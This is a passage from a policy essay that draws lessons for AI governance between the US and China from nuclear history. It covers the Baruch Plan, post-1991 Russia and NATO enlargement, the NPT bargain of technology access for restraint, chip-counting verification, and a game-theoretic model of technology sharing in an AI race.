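Confidence in a long lead made American officials less interested in a bargain, and many thought they didn't need to concede much. Some generals and intellectuals called for a preventive attack, but the American atomic monopoly was too weak to stop the Soviet programme by force. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where many of the Soviet sites were. Military planners also expected the Soviet army to respond by overrunning western Europe.

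A fairer plan would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each enough to produce failure. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, opposed foreign inspectors and did not seem to fear an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project. American support was also shallow, since many officials wanted the bomb to balance the Soviet army. And any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed secrets the Soviet Union relied on for its safety.

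The evidence about Stalin makes this judgement persuasive, although historians have had much less Soviet material than American. But neither side offered a fair sequence in the 1946 talks, so we don't know whether a more cautious rival would have accepted one. In an AI agreement, the two governments could take matching steps at the same time. For example, each might open one data centre to inspectors, and go on to the next only if both had done so. This would reduce the loss if either side walked out, but the steps would still be unequal if one data centre held much more valuable secrets than the other.

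Zaidi and Dafoe also list differences that would make AI harder to control. Private companies develop most of it, many industries already use it, and outsiders can detect its development less easily than a nuclear test. A country with enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and strike back also gains little from having more, but there is no obvious limit to the value of better AI. The Soviet Union could feel fairly safe with a smaller arsenal than America's, while a country trailing in AI might not feel safe with any fixed gap.

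Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted controls may be much more feasible than an international monopoly over a dangerous technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was far weaker than the agency proposed in the 1946 plans, but governments were willing to join it.

### Russia after 1991

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 without having lost a war to the United States. Russia kept about half of the Soviet population and most of the Soviet nuclear weapons, but lost control of eastern Europe and the other Soviet republics. Its economy shrank by roughly 40% during the 1990s. The United States responded mainly by offering Russia help with its nuclear weapons, economic aid and a limited role in Western institutions.

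**Securing the weapons.** James Baker, the US secretary of state, flew to Moscow that December to find out who would control about 30,000 nuclear weapons. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, told him how the launch system worked. In her 2021 essay *Containment Beyond the Cold War*, the historian Mary Sarotte treats this openness as a sign that Yeltsin wanted a new relationship with the West, though he also wanted American money and support against Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader.

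The United States and Russia worked to leave Russia as the only nuclear state among the Soviet successors. Under a programme named after the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, the United States paid to dismantle missiles, guard nuclear material and give weapons scientists civilian work. The programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons on their soil, Ukraine partly in return for a promise in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum to respect its borders.

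This part of the settlement worked because it served both sides. The United States worried less about stolen weapons, while Russia got money, fewer nuclear neighbours and the status of the Soviet Union's sole nuclear heir. The programme outlasted Yeltsin, and it was 2012 before Moscow declined to renew the original agreement.

**Aid and inclusion.** Western governments offered Russia more loans than grants, and the International Monetary Fund lent it about $20 billion during the 1990s. The American Conservative counts the failure to give Gorbachev more economic help among Washington's mistakes. Philip Zelikow, a historian and former White House official, makes almost the opposite complaint in *European Security, NATO–Russia Relations, and the Post–Cold War Order* (Herbst, Zelikow and colleagues, 2024), a set of five commentaries on a book by Sarotte. He argues that the Clinton administration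 pressed the IMF to keep lending although Russia wasn't carrying out the promised reforms. When Russia's economy collapsed in 1998, many Russians associated the United States with the chaos. Zelikow considers this a worse failure than enlarging NATO.

Russia joined NATO's Partnership for Peace, a programme of military cooperation open to former communist countries. In 1997 it signed the NATO-Russia Founding Act, which set up a joint council between Russia and the alliance, and it joined what became the Group of Eight leading industrial democracies. None of this gave Russia a veto over NATO's decisions. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined the alliance in 1999, and seven more countries followed in 2004, including Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had been part of the Soviet Union. In 2008 NATO declared that Ukraine and Georgia would become members one day, but gave them neither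 a date nor a formal plan for joining.

Russia invaded Georgia that August, seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

**Some critics argue that NATO enlargement bred Russian revanchism.** George Kennan, who had shaped American policy in the 1940s, predicted in 1997 that enlargement would inflame nationalist and anti-Western opinion in Russia. The Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis also considered enlargement a mistake because it treated a former enemy without magnanimity. After 2014, the political scientist John Mearsheimer blamed the Ukraine crisis mostly on the United States. He argued that Russia acted as any great power would when a hostile alliance approached its border, and later described the 2022 invasion as an attempt to stop Ukraine from becoming a Western stronghold.

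Sarotte argues more narrowly that eastern European countries had good reason to join NATO and that admitting them was justified, but that Washington did it in the way most likely to anger Moscow. The Partnership for Peace could have brought countries in gradually, with the kind of limits on foreign bases and nuclear weapons that Norway adopted during the Cold War. It also had room for Ukraine, which President Clinton called "the linchpin of the whole idea" in January 1994.

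Clinton changed course in late 1994. Yeltsin had sent tanks against his own parliament in 1993 and then started a war in Chechnya, a breakaway region of Russia. The Republicans had also won Congress on a platform that included enlarging NATO. The State Department insisted that all new members receive full security guarantees. William Perry, the defense secretary, almost resigned because he feared that enlargement would undo progress in arms control.

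**The case for domestic causes and imperial aims.** Goldgeier and Taylor (2025) argue in *NATO Did Not Cause Putin's Imperial War* that Vladimir Putin, Yeltsin's successor, invaded Ukraine because he wanted to control it and had failed to do so by other means. They point out that France and Germany had blocked a NATO membership plan for Ukraine in 2008, and that Chancellor Olaf Scholz told Putin shortly before the invasion that Ukraine would not join within the next thirty years. Before Russia seized Crimea, most Ukrainians did not want to join NATO.

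The military evidence also counts against Mearsheimer. By 2014 the United States had withdrawn 80% of its troops and all of its roughly 6,000 main battle tanks from Europe. *NATO enlargement* (Marten 2020) finds that Russia did little to strengthen its defences opposite NATO before 2014, which would be odd if it expected an attack. Russian specialists recognised that the small new members were difficult to defend and made the alliance weaker. The one exception Marten finds is that American-backed upgrades to bases in Romania and Bulgaria seem to have worried the Kremlin.

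The order of events also supports the domestic explanation. John Herbst, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, notes that Russia backed separatists in Georgia and Moldova in the first years after the Soviet collapse, before any serious public debate about admitting particular countries to NATO. An extreme nationalist party came first in Russia's parliamentary vote of December 1993, a year before Clinton's shift. These facts show that enlargement did not create Russian nationalism or Moscow's wish to dominate its neighbours, though it may still have done harm later.

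Putin has often said that the West broke a promise not to expand NATO. In February 1990, while discussing German reunification, Baker asked Gorbachev whether he would accept a united Germany in NATO if the alliance moved "not one inch" eastward. The White House soon dropped the idea, and the treaty that Moscow signed that year allowed the former East Germany into NATO. Sarotte calls Putin's version a "betrayal myth". But Gorbachev had heard the words, and Putin's later use of them shows how an informal offer can become a grievance even when the final treaty contradicts it.

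Petr Luňák, another commentator on Sarotte's book, thinks gradual enlargement would have made no difference. By May 1995 Yeltsin saw "nothing but humiliation" for Russia in NATO's expansion, and Luňák argues that Yeltsin objected to enlargement itself, whatever its timing. Daniel Hamilton, a former State Department official, adds that NATO did accept limits on its forces in new members' territory. It promised in 1997 not to station substantial combat forces there permanently, and it sent only small rotating units after Russia seized Crimea.

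Yeltsin was less consistent than Luňák suggests. The historian Robert Service recalls that Yeltsin told Poland's president in 1993 that Russia did not object to Poland joining NATO, but retracted this within weeks. Yeltsin also called the Partnership for Peace brilliant when he believed it would replace membership. This leaves some room for Sarotte's alternative. Most of the relevant Russian archives remain closed, so she and her critics both have to rely largely on Western records to infer what Moscow would have accepted.

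Goldgeier and Taylor's explanation fits the invasion of Ukraine better than Mearsheimer's because it accounts for Putin's insistence on controlling a country that was not about to join NATO. NATO enlargement still contributed to the hostility. Marten calls it a marker of Russia's declining status, and Putin complained in 2024 that the West had always put Russia "in its place". The historian Sergey Radchenko observed that Putin's complaint was about status and hierarchy, not security.

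Russia lost status mainly because the Soviet Union had collapsed, and no American policy could have restored that status. Washington could have avoided some friction, such as the anger in Moscow over NATO's 2008 declaration that Ukraine would one day join, which did not protect Ukraine. But Russia has not invaded a NATO member, and refusing to admit any new members would have left eastern Europe exposed to the same pressure as Georgia and Ukraine.

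A leading AI power would face a similar choice about its rival's neighbours. If it offered them advanced AI and protection, the rival might call this encirclement, but if it refused, they could become easier for the rival to coerce. The joint council with NATO gave Russia a seat but little influence over the decisions it cared about most. A leading power could offer its rival a real vote on shared dangers, such as limits on AI that improves itself, without letting it decide which other countries may have AI or allies. The rival might still reject this offer, as Russia probably would have, if it mainly wanted to control its neighbours.

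## Trading technology access for restraint: the nuclear nonproliferation bargain

While the Baruch Plan talks were failing, the United States turned to secrecy to protect its lead. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 classified the entire nuclear programme and effectively banned the release of sensitive data even on industrial uses, according to the Arms Control Association. Secrecy did not preserve the American monopoly for long, and by 1952 Britain had the bomb too.

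In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the United Nations in December, President Dwight Eisenhower (1953) conceded that nuclear knowledge would eventually spread to other countries, "possibly all others". He suggested that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. The agency could start small, without first settling the arguments about worldwide inspection that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

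His speech became the basis for a bargain in which a state gets access to a technology's peaceful uses and gives up its dangerous ones. In the simplified model, access increases the state's share (s). It can also increase the chance that a weapons programme succeeds (p), because a country that can run reactors already has some of the people and materials it would need. Suppose access adds 0.05 to a state's share but raises a secret programme's chance of success by 0.1. Access then makes cheating more attractive, unless inspections and the threat of losing supplies reduce the payoff from cheating by at least 0.05.

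Congress relaxed nuclear secrecy rules in 1954, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Nephew and Bowen (2025) point out in *Updating the 'Atoms for Peace' bargain for the new nuclear age* that the agency's statute lists spreading peaceful technology first among its tasks and gives less weight to control. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. By then Washington and Moscow both wanted a treaty to stop other countries from following.

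### What the treaty requires of each side

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). This definition covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other country can join only as a state without nuclear weapons.

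| Article | States with nuclear weapons | States without them |
|---|---|---|
| I | Must not transfer weapons to anyone, or help states without them to get them | No duty |
| II | No duty | Must not make, acquire or seek help in making weapons |
| III | May export nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without weapons only under IAEA safeguards | Same export rule, and must accept safeguards on all their own peaceful nuclear material |
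| IV | Have a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and should help other members develop it if they can | Same right and duty |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament | Same duty |

The treaty's obligations differ greatly in precision. A state without weapons must conclude an inspection agreement within a fixed period, while Article VI sets no date for disarmament and no penalty for failing to disarm. Any member can also leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, a State Department analyst warned in 1968 that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" inside the treaty, then withdraw and quickly build a weapon. The analyst recommended that the United States stay engaged around the world so that vulnerable countries would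 not feel they needed a bomb.

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty, but they needed weaker states to sign it, and those states won changes to the draft. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) uses declassified American records to trace what they obtained. In April 1967 Henry Owen, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, reported that these states feared "being frozen indefinitely into second class status". The joint draft of August 1967 included an article on peaceful uses of nuclear energy but mentioned disarmament only in the preamble.

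In September Jorge Castañeda, Mexico's ambassador to the disarmament talks in Geneva, proposed strengthening both commitments. His version gave countries with nuclear technology a "duty" to help others develop it, and required the nuclear powers to negotiate an end to all tests, a halt to production and the elimination of their stockpiles. Washington and Moscow rejected the word "duty" but accepted a Nigerian suggestion that they should "facilitate" the exchange of technology. They also agreed to a separate article on disarmament, without Castañeda's list of measures. Sweden then persuaded them to mention nuclear disarmament explicitly.

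Timerbaev (1999), in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, argues that countries without nuclear weapons would have refused to sign a treaty with no disarmament pledge. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, stresses that the pledge fell far short of what most of these countries had wanted. Both accounts are plausible, since the superpowers needed signatures and offered roughly the least that would secure them. India, which objected to the permanent division between countries with and without nuclear weapons, never signed.

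The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a technology bargain, and some of the negotiating records support him. Italy and West Germany mainly wanted assurance that the treaty would not restrict the nuclear industries they were already building, and the Japanese foreign minister, Takeo Miki, asked for the same. British negotiators spent far more effort on NATO's nuclear arrangements and on inspections than on Article IV. Some countries may also have joined because their neighbours would give up nuclear weapons too, which they valued more than a reactor.

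Mexico's amendments, however, asked for help "especially in the territories" of countries without nuclear weapons, so technology mattered to some of the poorer states. For industrial countries, Article IV was closer to a promise that they would lose nothing by their restraint. This difference is relevant to AI because a leading power might win over a country with no AI industry by offering services, while a country with strong AI companies would first want assurance that it could keep them.

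### Inspection and conditional supply

IAEA safeguards work much like a financial audit. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the records, measure samples, seal containers and install cameras. They look for missing material in amounts large enough for a bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

Most of the proliferation risk comes from two technologies, enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, usually to below 5% for power reactors and to about 90% for weapons, and the same centrifuges can do both. Reprocessing extracts plutonium, which can also be used in weapons, from used reactor fuel. The treaty bans neither technology, so a country can come close to having a weapon without breaking its terms.

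The original safeguards also had a serious gap. Inspectors mainly checked the sites a country had declared, and after the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had worked on a bomb at undeclared sites. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access so they can judge whether a declaration is complete. By March 2023 it was in force in 141 countries, but it remains voluntary.

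In 1955 Canada agreed to give India a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the United States supplied 21 tons of heavy water for it the next year. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* explains that the reactor's design was ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974 and called the test a peaceful explosion.

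Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by meeting in London in 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Under its guidelines, published in 1978, members should export listed goods only under safeguards and show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group added goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses and began to require that buyers accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, not just on the imported goods.

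The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding, and its members have made exceptions. In 2008 the group exempted India from the requirement for full safeguards, largely because the United States wanted closer relations with India. The exemption gave India access to foreign reactors and fuel while it kept its nuclear weapons and stayed outside the Nonproliferation Treaty.

The United States adds conditions of its own. Before exporting reactors or fuel, it must sign a 123 agreement, named after a section of the 1954 Atomic Energy Act. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates accepted the Additional Protocol and gave up enrichment and reprocessing, terms that became known as the "gold standard". Taiwan later accepted similar terms, but few other countries have. Vietnam renounced enrichment only in its agreement's preamble, which has no legal force.

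The newest agreement may abandon the standard. On 22 July 2026 the United States signed a 123 agreement with Saudi Arabia, whose crown prince has said that the kingdom would acquire a nuclear bomb if Iran did. The terms are not public, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reports that they omit the Additional Protocol and include a two-year study of whether Saudi enrichment would be commercially viable. President Trump has since claimed that the deal does not cover enrichment, and Congress had not received the text when the institute published its analysis in September. Mintz and Sharp (2026), in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, find this tolerance of possible Saudi enrichment hard to reconcile with the administration's demand for zero enrichment in Iran. The UAE warned in 2009 that its own restraint depended on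 no neighbour getting better terms.

### Whether access produced restraint

About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) attribute this gap partly to shared technology and partly to alliances. Nephew and Bowen add that no country has developed nuclear weapons while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Membership may not explain that record, because countries that didn't want a bomb were also the most likely to join. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 study and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But they measured the effect of joining the treaty, not of the technology that came with it.

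The main studies of nuclear assistance suggest that it can make weapons programmes more likely. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. He found this link even for help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

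Matthew Kroenig's 2009 article *Importing the Bomb* looked at a much narrower category, sensitive assistance, which covers help with designing a weapon, large transfers of weapons-grade material, and help with building enrichment or reprocessing plants. The article found that recipients were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's 2014 study of the IAEA's own aid projects found that countries receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to have weapons programmes.

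Kroenig's result is the easiest to explain, because a country with an enrichment plant has overcome one of the main obstacles to a bomb. Fuhrmann's broader finding is less certain, because a government that already hoped to build a bomb would have good reason to ask for reactors first. The ambition would then explain the assistance. A signed agreement also doesn't show how much equipment or training the supplier delivered.

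How suppliers choose recipients also complicates the comparison. In a separate study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that countries give nuclear help mainly to their allies, to the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, to other democracies. An enemy's enemy probably faces a serious threat and may therefore want a bomb, which would make assistance look more dangerous than it is. An ally under American protection has less need for a bomb, which would make assistance look safer than it is.

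Other studies suggest that access helped. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found in *Supply to Deny* (2020) that American nuclear assistance drew countries into nonproliferation agreements. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to weapons, because they make a secret weapons programme easier to detect and give the country more to lose from sanctions. These results are compatible with Fuhrmann's because the same reactor can bring a country under inspection and teach its engineers skills they would need for a bomb, so the net effect depends on what the supplier sells and what the buyer would lose by cheating.

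In South Korea's case, the effect of access to nuclear technology is hard to separate from that of the American alliance. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of troops, and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Washington threatened to hold up loans for a power reactor and hinted that the alliance was at risk. South Korea joined the treaty in 1975 and cancelled the French plant in 1976. It kept both its American reactors and American protection, so it is unclear whether either would have been enough alone.

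The UAE accepted the gold standard mostly to show that a country could have a large, modern nuclear industry without enrichment or reprocessing. Taiwan, the only other country to accept it, probably cared more about keeping American support against China. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, Cleary concludes from several cases that rewards and threats work best when a country believes its whole relationship with Washington is at stake.

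According to CSSS's *A Short History of the NPT Review Process, 1970-2000* (2019), the treaty also gave other states a solid basis for coercing a country that broke its binding promise not to acquire weapons. Access to technology seems to have worked mainly as a supplement to protection and pressure. A leading AI power should therefore not expect such access to win much restraint from a country that it neither protects nor can credibly penalise.

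### The two-tier grievance

The nuclear powers have kept only part of their promise to disarm. Burr notes that Washington and Moscow have cut their arsenals by 85% from Cold War levels. But the United States never ratified the comprehensive test ban it signed in 1996, and talks on ending the production of bomb material stalled. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, has expired.

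Countries without nuclear weapons also gave up one of their best means of pressure. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members would decide how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Countries without weapons can still complain at the review conferences held about every five years, but they can no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse. This left them with the commitment problem, because they had kept their side of the bargain and were still waiting for the nuclear powers to keep theirs.

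The review conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to fail. The immediate cause was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on the sentence, while Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also treats the dispute over Iran as the main cause, but adds that another dispute might have prevented agreement anyway.

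The five nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final version dropped or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, the expansion of arsenals, a successor to New START, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said nuclear powers were wrong to assume that others would keep their promises if the nuclear powers did not keep their own.

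So far few countries have left the treaty over this grievance. Of the 191 parties, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. The grievance's main harm has been to make the rules hard to improve. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed making the Additional Protocol a condition of all nuclear supply and ending sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have it. Some states refused new restrictions until Israel joined the treaty, and others said the suppliers were already denying them technology they had been promised. Nephew and Bowen describe a widespread and "arguably justified" feeling that a cartel controls access to a lucrative industry.

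An AI agreement would need to change its rules much more often than the nuclear treaty has, because the technology changes faster. Resentment slowed changes to the nuclear rules, and a similar delay could leave an AI agreement out of date within a few years.

### A proposal to update the bargain

Nephew and Bowen think the American offer has become too weak for the conditions attached to it. The two reactors most recently completed in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took more than twice the planned time and money. Work on another pair in South Carolina stopped after $9 billion of spending. Russia and China build more regularly, lend on better terms and ask for fewer nonproliferation promises. Brennan (2025) likewise argues in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Leadership* that the United States is losing influence over global rules along with its share of the export market.

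They therefore propose larger rewards for countries that legally commit not to host enrichment or reprocessing plants:

- **Finance.** The US government could cover up to 85% of the cost of a limited number of new reactors, perhaps 2,000 to 5,000 megawatts in total.
- **Fuel services.** The United States, Britain and France could jointly guarantee enrichment and reprocessing at market prices, so that a customer would not depend on one supplier.
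- **Long-term licences.** Washington could approve all future fuel exports at once instead of reviewing each refuelling.

They would also have the World Bank support reactors only in countries where the Additional Protocol is in force. American negotiators could ask for less when the exported technology is a sealed "black box" that the buyer cannot easily copy.

The fuel-service guarantee is the most useful idea for AI, because it addresses the fear that a supplier will later exploit its position. A country that gave up training its own frontier models would want the same assurance, which could be more believable from several independent providers than from one. The weakness, which Nephew and Bowen acknowledge, is that such a bargain may work only before a country has built anything expensive to give up. The UAE had no enrichment plant in 2009, whereas China already has AI laboratories, chipmakers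 and some of the world's best open-weight models.

### Whether AI is similar enough

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have cited the IAEA as an example for governing AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison is misleading for three reasons. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. Its ingredients are harder to control than plutonium or enriched uranium, since smugglers have moved advanced chips in large numbers and anyone can copy software. And the value of AI rises gradually with its quality, whereas even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

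Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe make a more precise objection in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They classify technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely the economy and the armed forces use them. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to examine them closely. If the technology is also widely used, those inspections expose many military and commercial secrets. AI has both problems. Uranium enrichment for fuel can also look like enrichment for bombs, but it takes place in a few plants, so a country can open them to inspectors without revealing much else.

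Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for counting chips because training the most advanced models takes huge, expensive and visible data centres. Many steps in producing their chips depend on only one to three companies, while each of the industrial goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield estimates that the largest training run in 2030 could use five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Under his proposal, a country could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation. *Chips for Peace*, by Cullen O'Keefe, similarly links access to restraint.

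Inspectors could check declared data centres without seeing what their computers are working on. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too late may be busy with an unreported training run. If a company secretly diverted 1% of a data centre's chips, an auditor who tested 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one diverted chip, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

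The calculation assumes that the auditor has a complete list of chips, and a similar assumption failed in Iraq. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity, recording every change of owner and auditing the records at random. This registry would still miss chips sold before it began and any that a country made for itself and did not report.

A limit on computing power is also hard to set, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. A fixed limit would therefore allow more dangerous models every year, whereas 25 kilograms of uranium-235 will be as dangerous in 20 years as it is now. Belfield expects the threshold for extra scrutiny to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems. But an agreement meant to prevent a particular capability would have to lower its threshold as methods improved. Belfield accepts that better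 algorithms, or training spread across many small sites, would weaken his case.

Counting chips is therefore a good answer to the claim that nobody can monitor AI, but only a partial answer to Vaynman and Volpe, because it can show how much computing a country does but not whether the resulting AI will design medicines or guide missiles. An agreement would be easier to verify if it limited the size of training runs, or the number of chips in one place, whatever their purpose. The Acheson-Lilienthal report applied the same logic to secret uranium mines. Limiting AI this way would also stop some harmless and valuable work, so the leading power would have to offer more in return.

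The form of access matters too. Selling AI services over the internet resembles selling reactor fuel, because the supplier can stop deliveries if the buyer breaks the agreement. Handing over a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is closer to supplying an enrichment plant, because the supplier can't take them back. A trailing rival can still gain some capability from a service through distillation, which means training its own model on the service's outputs, but this gives it much less lasting help with a secret programme than having the weights would.

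The nuclear treaty is a better guide to dealing with smaller countries than with a main rival. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote it together, kept their own arsenals and asked almost every other country to go without nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear technology. The closest equivalent in AI would be an American and Chinese agreement to offer other countries safe AI services if they did not build the most dangerous systems. If the United States made this offer alone, countries that disliked the conditions could turn to Chinese models, much as Russia and China now sell reactors to countries that reject American terms.

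## When sharing technology can stop a race: a formal model

Most of the countries that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty had little chance of overtaking the superpowers. A trailing AI rival might still win the race, so it would give up more by agreeing to stop. Stafford and Trager built a mathematical model to find out when such a rival would stop racing in exchange for technology, and when the leader would keep supplying it. Their paper is a preliminary draft from July 2022, and GovAI, the research centre that issued it, still gives that date in its publication list, *International institutions and agreements*.

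### How the race works

Two states accumulate discoveries in AI, and one starts G discoveries ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to do research. Research costs 1 per period, and the model measures other payoffs in multiples of that cost. It produces a discovery with probability ν and an accident with probability φ. An accident does λ of harm to each state, whichever one caused it, so one state's research does expected harm of λφ per period to each.

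A discovery yields α in every later period. A state that alone has the discovery gets the full amount, while two states that both have it get α/2 each. Whenever a state goes beyond everything discovered so far, it has probability θ of reaching transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then gains τ and the loser loses κ in every later period. As in Fearon's model, δ is the discount factor.

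At the end of each period, the state that is ahead can give the other some of its discoveries. These carry no accident risk for the recipient, because the leader has already tested them.

If neither state responds to what the other did earlier, they race. Alternatively, they can make a deal in which the trailing state does no research and the leader hands over one older discovery whenever it makes a new one, which keeps the gap at G. The leader eventually reaches transformative AI and keeps it. If the trailing state does any research, or the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, both go back to racing and never cooperate again. Game theorists call this punishment a grim trigger.

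### The published example

In the paper's main example, a state that does research makes a discovery every two and a half periods on average (ν = 0.4), and each new discovery has a one in ten chance of ending the race (θ = 0.1). Each discovery yields a benefit of 0.9 per period (α), and one state's research causes expected accident damage of 0.25 to both states (λφ). The winner of the race gains 1 per period (τ), while the loser loses 4 (κ). The discount factor is 0.95.

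With these numbers the deal works only at a gap of 2. At a gap of 1 the trailing state defects, and at 3 or more the leader does. For each gap, the last two columns give the present value of keeping the deal minus that of breaking it, which shows how close these decisions are.

| Gap | Trailing state's chance of winning if it breaks the deal | Its chance if the leader breaks the deal | Trailing state's gain from keeping the deal | Leader's gain from keeping the deal |
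|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 24% | −5.0 | +2.7 |
| 2 | 24% | 17% | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 17% | 12% | +5.5 | −0.7 |

The deal gives the trailing state an average of 0.36 discoveries per period at no research cost. It would make 0.4 by doing its own research, but at a cost of 1 per period and with twice as many accidents worldwide. In return for the technology, it gives up any chance of reaching transformative AI first. That chance is worth more to it than the shared technology when it is one discovery behind, but less when it is two behind.

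The leader decides whether to share just after it has made a discovery. If it breaks the deal, it starts the race one discovery further ahead than the agreed gap. It also keeps the full value of a discovery it would otherwise have to split. At a gap of 2, these gains don't justify a 17% risk of losing. At a gap of 3, the risk falls to 12%, and the leader prefers to withhold the discovery.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, because the gap must be neither too small nor too large. They see a similar pattern in the nuclear treaty, where the superpowers offered civilian technology because several countries were close to being able to build a bomb.

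Lowering the stakes makes the deal impossible. If κ is 1 instead of 4, the trailing state would accept the deal at any gap because losing is less bad. But the leader also has less to fear from losing, so it refuses to share at any gap. Raising the stakes changes the gap at which a deal is possible. With κ at 8, a deal is possible only at a gap of 3. The trailing state would now rather race than accept the deal when it is two behind, while the leader is still worried enough to share when it is three ahead.

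The model measures the gap by the number of discoveries, and nobody knows how many discoveries a lead of several months represents. We therefore cannot use the example to determine whether the United States is now too close to China for a deal, too far ahead, or at the right distance.

### When the rival is too far behind

If the gap is so wide that the trailing state has practically no chance of winning, it may still want to do research because ordinary discoveries are useful in themselves. In the example, a period of research costs it 1, plus 0.25 in expected harm from its own accidents. The 0.4 chance of a discovery worth α/2 in every later period has a present value of 3.8α. The trailing state therefore continues if α is above about 0.33. If α is lower, it drops out without a deal, so the leader has no reason to share anything.

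If α is higher, the leader has to compare two amounts. Withholding a discovery gains it α/2 per period, while the rival's renewed research costs it λφ per period in accidents. Both amounts continue until transformative AI arrives, since the deal lets the leader keep its last discovery anyway. A leader that cannot be caught will therefore share only if

α/2 < λφ

With λφ at 0.25, a deal at a very wide gap is possible only if α is below 0.5. When α is between 0.33 and 0.5, the leader shares only to stop the rival from causing accidents. The published example sets α at 0.9, well above the 0.5 limit.

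A decisive AI lead would put the leader in the same position. It would no longer fear being overtaken, its main reason for keeping the deal in the published example. Its remaining reason would be fear of what the rival might do by accident. The United States had a similar motive in the 1990s, when it paid to secure Russian nuclear weapons even though Russia could not catch up. The motive is stronger when the rival's work is dangerous and weaker when AI is very profitable, because the leader then gains more by keeping its discoveries to itself.

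The leader's motive to share technology could also be weak because a rival that is far behind behaves carefully. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. They found that if the trailing state is not very capable, or the two states are only moderately hostile, the trailing state uses the risky technology only if it catches up. A leader that expected this would have little reason to share technology in exchange for the rival's restraint. A leader is most likely to keep sharing technology with rivals whose research could do serious harm even from far behind.

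### Why cash can fail where technology works

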